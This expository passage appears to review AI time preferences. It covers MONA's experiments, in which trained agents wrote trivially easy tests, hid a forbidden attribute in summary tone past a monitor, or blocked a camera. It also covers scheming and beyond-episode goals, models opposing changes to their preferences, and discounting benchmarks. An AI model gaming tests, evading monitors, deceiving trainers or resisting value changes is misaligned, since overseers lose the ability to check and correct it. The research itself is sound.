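The drawback of strict myopia is that a workshop agent with γ = 0 never builds the tool, because each stage of building immediately gives up a unit of output. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep the short horizon and still get useful long-term behaviour.

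Under MONA, the agent maximises the sum of the immediate reward and an approval score at each step. A judge, who may be a person or another model, sets the approval score by estimating how much the action will help later. The training algorithm never passes later rewards back to earlier actions. In the workshop, if a judge who understands tools gives an approval score of 1.1 for each stage of building, an agent with γ = 0 will build, because 1.1 is more than the 1 unit it gets from ordinary work. An observer who knew only about the output would infer a γ above 0.960, even though the foresight comes from the judge.

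The purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses early steps to set up a high score that its designers would not want it to have. This setup is a form of preparation, like building the tool, and an agent that counts only the present step's reward has no reason to do it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step affected what the agent learned to do in the first step.

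- **Writing code.** A language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, whose score depends mainly on how many of those tests it passes. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its programs were better.
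- **Reviewing loan applications.** A language model summarises an application without mentioning a personal characteristic that it is not supposed to use, and then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that using the characteristic would raise its score. With ordinary training, it learned to hide the information in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor missed it. With MONA, it did not, and it scored about as well as an agent can without the information.
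- **Pushing blocks.** On a small grid, an agent gets 1 unit for pushing a block into a hole, and each step costs 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. If the agent first uses one block to obstruct the camera, it can push in both.

Without discounting, obstructing the camera is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The one-step agent pushed a single block into the hole, as its designers intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to obstruct the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the judge's approval. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but at some horizon it still did the task without obstructing the camera.

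These demonstrations are small. The first two settings have only two steps per episode, and in the first, the researchers had to tell the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Still, the demonstrations show that shortening the horizon can remove a particular kind of bad behaviour even when nobody can detect it.

The result depends on the judge not looking at the actual outcome. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of a model make the decision and scoring the outcome. The trained model again learned to hide the information in its summaries. Its horizon was still one step, but the approval score now included the result of the next step.

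The MONA paper also describes a version with a horizon longer than a single step, in which the agent counts rewards over the next M steps and ignores everything after that, apart from the judge's approval. The horizon moves forward with each step, so each choice has a slightly later cut-off than the one before, and the agent's actions can influence one another in ways that are hard to predict.

MONA does not prevent bad behaviour that pays off in a single step, such as flattering the user or the judge. It also stops an agent from learning good strategies that the judge can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A judge would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for much more capable systems whose plans people could no longer check, and for these reasons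 did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Removing the reward for long-term plans doesn't guarantee that a system has no long-term goals, as Farquhar and colleagues accept. Models that learn to predict one token at a time write coherent paragraphs, and a developer who gives a model a consistent character may also give it aims that its reinforcement learning never rewarded.

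In an influential 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and that this goal could differ from the one the designers trained it on. Such a system would have a reason to deceive its trainers only if its goal extended past the next time they modified it, since otherwise it would gain nothing by protecting the goal.

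Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* asks whether models will fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. He calls the goals that would motivate this "beyond-episode goals" and thinks they are more likely to arise if developers train models to pursue long-term goals. Developers could do that with long episodes, or with short episodes designed to produce long-term optimisation. For example, a developer might reward a model for writing a good five-year business plan in a ten-minute episode.

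That second route is a problem for MONA, which also teaches long-term behaviour through short steps, by rewarding the agent for actions that a far-sighted judge approves. The agent gets no reward for its plan succeeding years later, but it may learn to want what the judge keeps approving.

Carlsmith then asks whether developers need to train for long-term goals at all. Berner and colleagues expected long-term planning to become more important as environments became more complex, and their agent won more often with a longer horizon. If that is typical, developers who keep horizons short will get worse performance.

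Richard Ngo questioned myopic training in 2020. His concern, as Farquhar and colleagues describe it, was that a system could learn to optimise for itself whatever the horizon of its training. A further objection is that myopic training moves the planning from the agent to the judge without making it safer. If an agent emails a supplier during ordinary training, a designer can wait for the reply before deciding whether to reward the agent. A myopic judge has to decide at once whether the email was a good idea, which means predicting its effects. If the judge approves whatever seems likely to bring in the most supplies, the agent will learn to gather resources and influence just as an ordinary agent would. If the judge waits to see the outcome, the agent again has a reason to arrange outcomes that only look good.

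Supporters of myopic training reply that a judge can reject an action without predicting all its consequences. A person asked to approve each step of a takeover would object early, even if the last step would yield many supplies. A dangerous plan would need a series of mistaken approvals, whereas a single error in an ordinary reward function can make the whole plan worthwhile to the agent.

The MONA experiments partly support both sides. The frozen-model version of the loan task confirms that approval based on outcomes brings the problem back. The other experiments show that even crude approval given in advance can teach useful behaviour, at least on short tasks that people understand well. The critics' point seems stronger for tasks that people don't understand, because the judge's predictions would be least reliable where the agent was most capable. None of the experiments tested whether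 the trained models had acquired goals that extended beyond an episode.

There is also an argument that training should work against such goals. Carlsmith notes that a scheming model must do extra reasoning, starting with the decision to go along with its training. If that reasoning uses tokens, a length discount lowers the model's reward. At γ = 0.9998 per token, 50 tokens of scheming would reduce the reward for a correct answer by about 1%. A model that aimed only to answer correctly would avoid this loss, so training would tend to favour it. This pressure would disappear if the scheming model could do the reasoning inside its network without writing it down, or if going along with training had become automatic.

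An experimenter could use the workshop to test whether an agent has a goal that extends beyond the episode. After training the agent in 100-step episodes, the experimenter could tell it that the workshop will now stay open past step 100, and offer it the chance to build the tool at step 75. An agent that wants output only before step 100 should refuse. An agent that builds the tool might want output after step 100, or might just have a habit of building whenever it can. To distinguish these, the experimenter could make the same offer in a workshop that will close at step 100, where only an agent with the habit would still build. Neither test would detect an agent that wants later output but refuses both times because it expects the experimenter to retrain it if it reveals this goal.

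## Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers infer a language model's time preferences from its choices, because it has no discount factor they can look up. The usual test offers the model a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Suppose a model takes $50 today over $60 in 30 days, but waits for $70. It then values a dollar in 30 days at between 50/70 and 50/60 of a dollar today, or about 71 to 83 cents. Researchers repeat the test at other delays and fit a discount curve to the results.

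A common discount curve is the hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kD), where k is the steepness and D is the delay in days. A reward loses half its value in 77 days at k = 0.013 and in 625 days at k = 0.0016.

### Two measurements of the same models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave four models a 27-question test that psychologists use on people, and chose the discount rate, k, that agreed with the most answers from each model. The k was below 0.005 for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, and for versions of Gemini and Claude. People in an earlier study had a k of about 0.013.

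These models are patient compared with people, but they still require returns far above bank interest. At k = 0.0016, the lowest value in the study, a model would choose $100 today unless it were offered at least $158 in a year. A person with k = 0.013 would want $575.

The researchers then tested how large the later sum had to be for the two Qwen models to switch from "now" to "later". They kept each question's immediate sum and delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one. They also repeated both tests with the models playing a heroin user in treatment, because heroin users in the earlier study had discounted about twice as steeply as other people.

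| Subject | k from the questionnaire | Mean k at switching points | Questions with a switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.076 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 0.088 | 24 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.084 | 8 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 0.039 | 9 of 27 |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | – | – |
| Heroin users | 0.025 | – | – |

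Both models look less patient than people when measured by the second method. Qwen3-4B's mean k is 30 times its questionnaire result. A few extreme answers raise that mean, but the median, 0.018, is still seven times the questionnaire result. The human figures come only from the questionnaire, so comparing them with the switching points mixes two methods.

The two results could differ this much if the length of the delay has little effect on a model's choices. If a model chose the later sum whenever it was at least 20% larger, its switching point would imply a k of 0.029 for a 7-day delay and 0.00125 for a 160-day delay, so no single k would describe its choices.

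The missing switching points are also hard to interpret. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat them as signs of extreme impatience, and some clearly are. When Qwen3-4B explained its reasoning before answering, it took $31 today over $620 in a week. But Qwen3-8B, answering as a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately. A model that waits even when it gains no extra money has no switching point either, so some of the missing ones may reflect extreme patience.

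The models' explanations don't settle the matter. In one answer, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose "later". On two versions of another question, with later sums of $924 and $925, it gave nearly the same reasons for taking $47 today, but chose "now" in the first and "later" in the second. When Qwen3-8B reasoned as a heroin user, it chose "later" on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote that waiting might help its recovery. It seems to have followed a familiar story about a patient in treatment, but the real patients chose the opposite way.

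### The shape of the curve

*Utility Engineering* (2025) has models choose between $1,000 now and other sums after delays of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices come close to a hyperbolic discount curve, and the fit to such a curve improves as models get larger.

The shape of the discount curve matters most at long delays. Suppose two models both halve the value of money delayed by 12 months, but one discounts exponentially and the other hyperbolically. For the exponential model, $1,000 now would be equivalent to $32,000 in 60 months. For the hyperbolic model, it would be equivalent to only $6,000.

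The trend with size might mean that larger models come to discount the future as people do. Better imitation of people's answers could also produce the trend, because people discount roughly hyperbolically and the models learned from human writing.

A hyperbolic curve also doesn't show that a model would abandon its plans. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for preference reversals that offers a model the same kind of choice twice, once with the smaller reward available immediately and once with both rewards far in the future. The model makes both choices from today's standpoint. To test whether it sticks to a plan, researchers would have to let it commit to the larger reward, tell it that the time had passed, and offer the choice again.

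Many models may not have a stable discount curve of any shape. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models larger, later rewards of about $25, $55 or $85 against smaller, sooner ones. A subject that discounts should wait more often when the later reward is proportionally larger, and less often when the delay is longer. Most models did not follow this pattern, including several that reasoned before answering. One can still fit a discount parameter k to such answers, but it doesn't predict a model's next answer well.

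### Are newer models more patient?

*LLM economicus?* (2024) found the opposite of the 2026 questionnaire result. Every model it tested discounted more steeply than people, for sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years.

Models may have become more patient since then, but the two studies used different models, delays and methods. The two tests of Qwen3-4B show that the same model can score above the human figure with one method and below it with another.

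Wording and language also change the models' answers. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated GPT-4's yearly discount rate at 172% to 195% in languages that don't require speakers to mark the future grammatically, and at 195% to 221% in languages that do. *CogBench* (2024) asked each model only 10 to 13 questions, in a single run. That may be enough to show a general preference for getting money sooner, but not to show whether the preference holds when the wording changes.

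*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a prompt can shift a model's choices. It compared each model's answers under prompts that favoured the future with its answers under prompts that favoured the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adapted their choices to a person's identity or location.

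Mazyaki and colleagues also report that these models take a future-oriented view when they decide as an AI. This might be the models' own preference, but "an AI decision maker" could also be another role they play, like the heroin user.

### Investments with a deadline

Researchers can use a deadline to test a model's choices without knowing how patient the model ought to be. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also included a deadline. When the deadline is one, two or five years, the $20,000 is the right choice at any discount rate, because the larger sum would come too late.

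Each model answered 960 prompts, 288 of which had one of these three deadlines. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
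| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage, chose money that would arrive too late. The rate was near half because the model nearly always picked the option listed first, not because it found the two options equally good. Swapping their order changed its answer in at least 94% of cases. The size of the later sum made almost no difference.

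The strongest models did much better. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 made the right choice in 95% to 100% of these prompts.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeeded by following a fixed rule, "under 10 years means short-term", without working out which option could arrive by the deadline. But the larger sum always arrived after exactly ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same answers as the rule. Varying the payment date would distinguish the two explanations. At deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both sums arrive in time, the smaller Claude models' answers often depended on the order of the options, which is better evidence for a fixed rule.

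The questionnaire poorly predicted Qwen3-4B's choices in the prompts without a deadline. At k = 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years only about $9,900, so Qwen3-4B should take the $20,000, but it chose the $100,000 in 97% of prompts. The questionnaire's delays are much shorter than ten years, so its k may not apply to such a long wait.

An average can also look like moderate patience when a model's choices depend largely on the order of the options. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 55% of the time overall, but 94% of the time when that option appeared second and 17% when it appeared first.

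### Steering time preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's preferences directly using activation steering, which edits a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They took 300 pairs of answers, each with one answer focused on the present and one on the long term, and calculated the average difference between the activations that the two kinds produced. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations while it processed other text.

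On 20 test prompts, the strongest setting raised the odds of the long-term answer relative to the short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. This figure comes from the average probability of each word fragment in the two answers, so it doesn't mean the model chose long-term options 3.4 times as often.

Steering also changed the model's replies to 13 open-ended questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the replies on a scale from −10 (short-term thinking) to +10 (long-term thinking). The largest average shifts were 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 towards the short term. Stronger steering made the text incoherent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not check these ratings against human judgement.

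Part of the effect may be a change of style. One of their pairs contrasts "Firefighting and troubleshooting" with "Culture-building and capability development", which differ in tone as well as in time. They acknowledge that the steering direction may include features that only correlate with time preference. They measured the direction's effect on wording and probabilities, not on whether the model respected investment deadlines.

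The model's activations contained information about the deadlines, with time horizons arranged in order from seconds to centuries. But the model's choices at one to five years depended mostly on which option came first. Showing that a model represents a date therefore doesn't show that it uses the date well when it chooses.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied these internal mechanisms mainly in one small model and in financial scenarios. All of their tests were single exchanges, but they note that time preferences matter most for agents that act over many steps, during which the model's internal representations may change.

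### Running a business over many days

Simulated businesses come closer to that situation, because an agent's early decisions affect how much money it has later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a vending machine business. The model's score is its net worth at the end, which counts its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at the price it paid.

The results were erratic. Even the best models sometimes failed to sell a single item, and on average every model eventually stagnated.

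Impatience can't easily explain why an agent would sell none of its stock when it could sell at a profit. Not selling leaves the agent with less money both now and later, so no set of positive time weights makes it the best policy for an agent whose objective is to make money.

A failure to reorder stock is less clear, because the agent pays first and earns later, so steep discounting could explain it. Suppose an item costs $1 and sells for $2 a week later. Refusing to buy it makes sense only if the agent discounts money by at least half over a week. The people in the questionnaire study discounted money by half over 77 days. Incompetence is therefore a more plausible explanation than discounting, unless the profit is small or the item sells slowly.

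*AutoVend* (2026) is a harder test with 20 vending sites, shared stock, delivery delays, and charges for physical work such as restocking. Over 180 simulated days, four of the five language model agents did worse than a simple program that managed stock by fixed rules. This suggests the four agents managed stock badly, but the ranking alone doesn't rule out impatience, since an agent that cared only about the first month might also finish behind the program.

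Final scores don't show whether an agent invested, hoarded or ran down its stock. In *Vending-Bench*, an agent that buys $500 of stock on the last day has the same net worth as one that keeps the $500. Agents therefore have no incentive to run down their stock before the end, so leftover stock isn't evidence that an agent was planning for later.

A better test would count leftover stock as worthless and vary the end date given to the agent. Suppose an order takes 5 days to arrive and 10 days to sell. An agent that wants money by the end date should stop placing full orders when fewer than 15 days remain. An agent that keeps ordering at the same rate under every end date either ignores the date or values something after it. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the agent to calculate whether its last order would sell in time. If it calculates correctly and orders anyway,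 this would rule out bad arithmetic.

### What choices about dollars can show

If a model gives financial advice or manages someone's money, its choices about dollars are the behaviour that matters. A model that recommends an investment because it is listed first gives bad advice, whatever its objective.

The same choices are much weaker evidence about how a model weights time when it pursues its own goals. The model neither receives the money nor waits for it. Its answer may reflect what it has read about sensible saving, the person it is imitating, or a guess about interest rates. A coding agent could advise a user to save for retirement and still skip ten minutes of testing that would prevent a week of repairs.

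*Utility Engineering* argues that models' stated choices reveal coherent values, which become stronger in larger models and may guide what models do in open-ended settings. But stated and open-ended choices seem only loosely connected in at least one small model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 36.6% on the paper's measure of how far a model's open-ended choices maximise the values inferred from its stated ones.

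The paper also tests whether a model would accept changes to its own preferences, by measuring how it ranks futures in which one of them has reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. An agent that acted on such a ranking would have a reason to protect its goals beyond the present task, but according to the paper, its results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

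Stronger evidence would come from choices in which the agent must delay its own work for a later benefit. For example, researchers could give a coding agent a fixed number of steps, tell it how many similar tasks lie ahead, and let it spend some of the steps on building a tool. Varying the number of tasks and the steps needed to build the tool would show whether the agent's choices follow a consistent break-even point. Even then, the result would describe how the agent weights time in that job under those instructions, and another prompt might change it.
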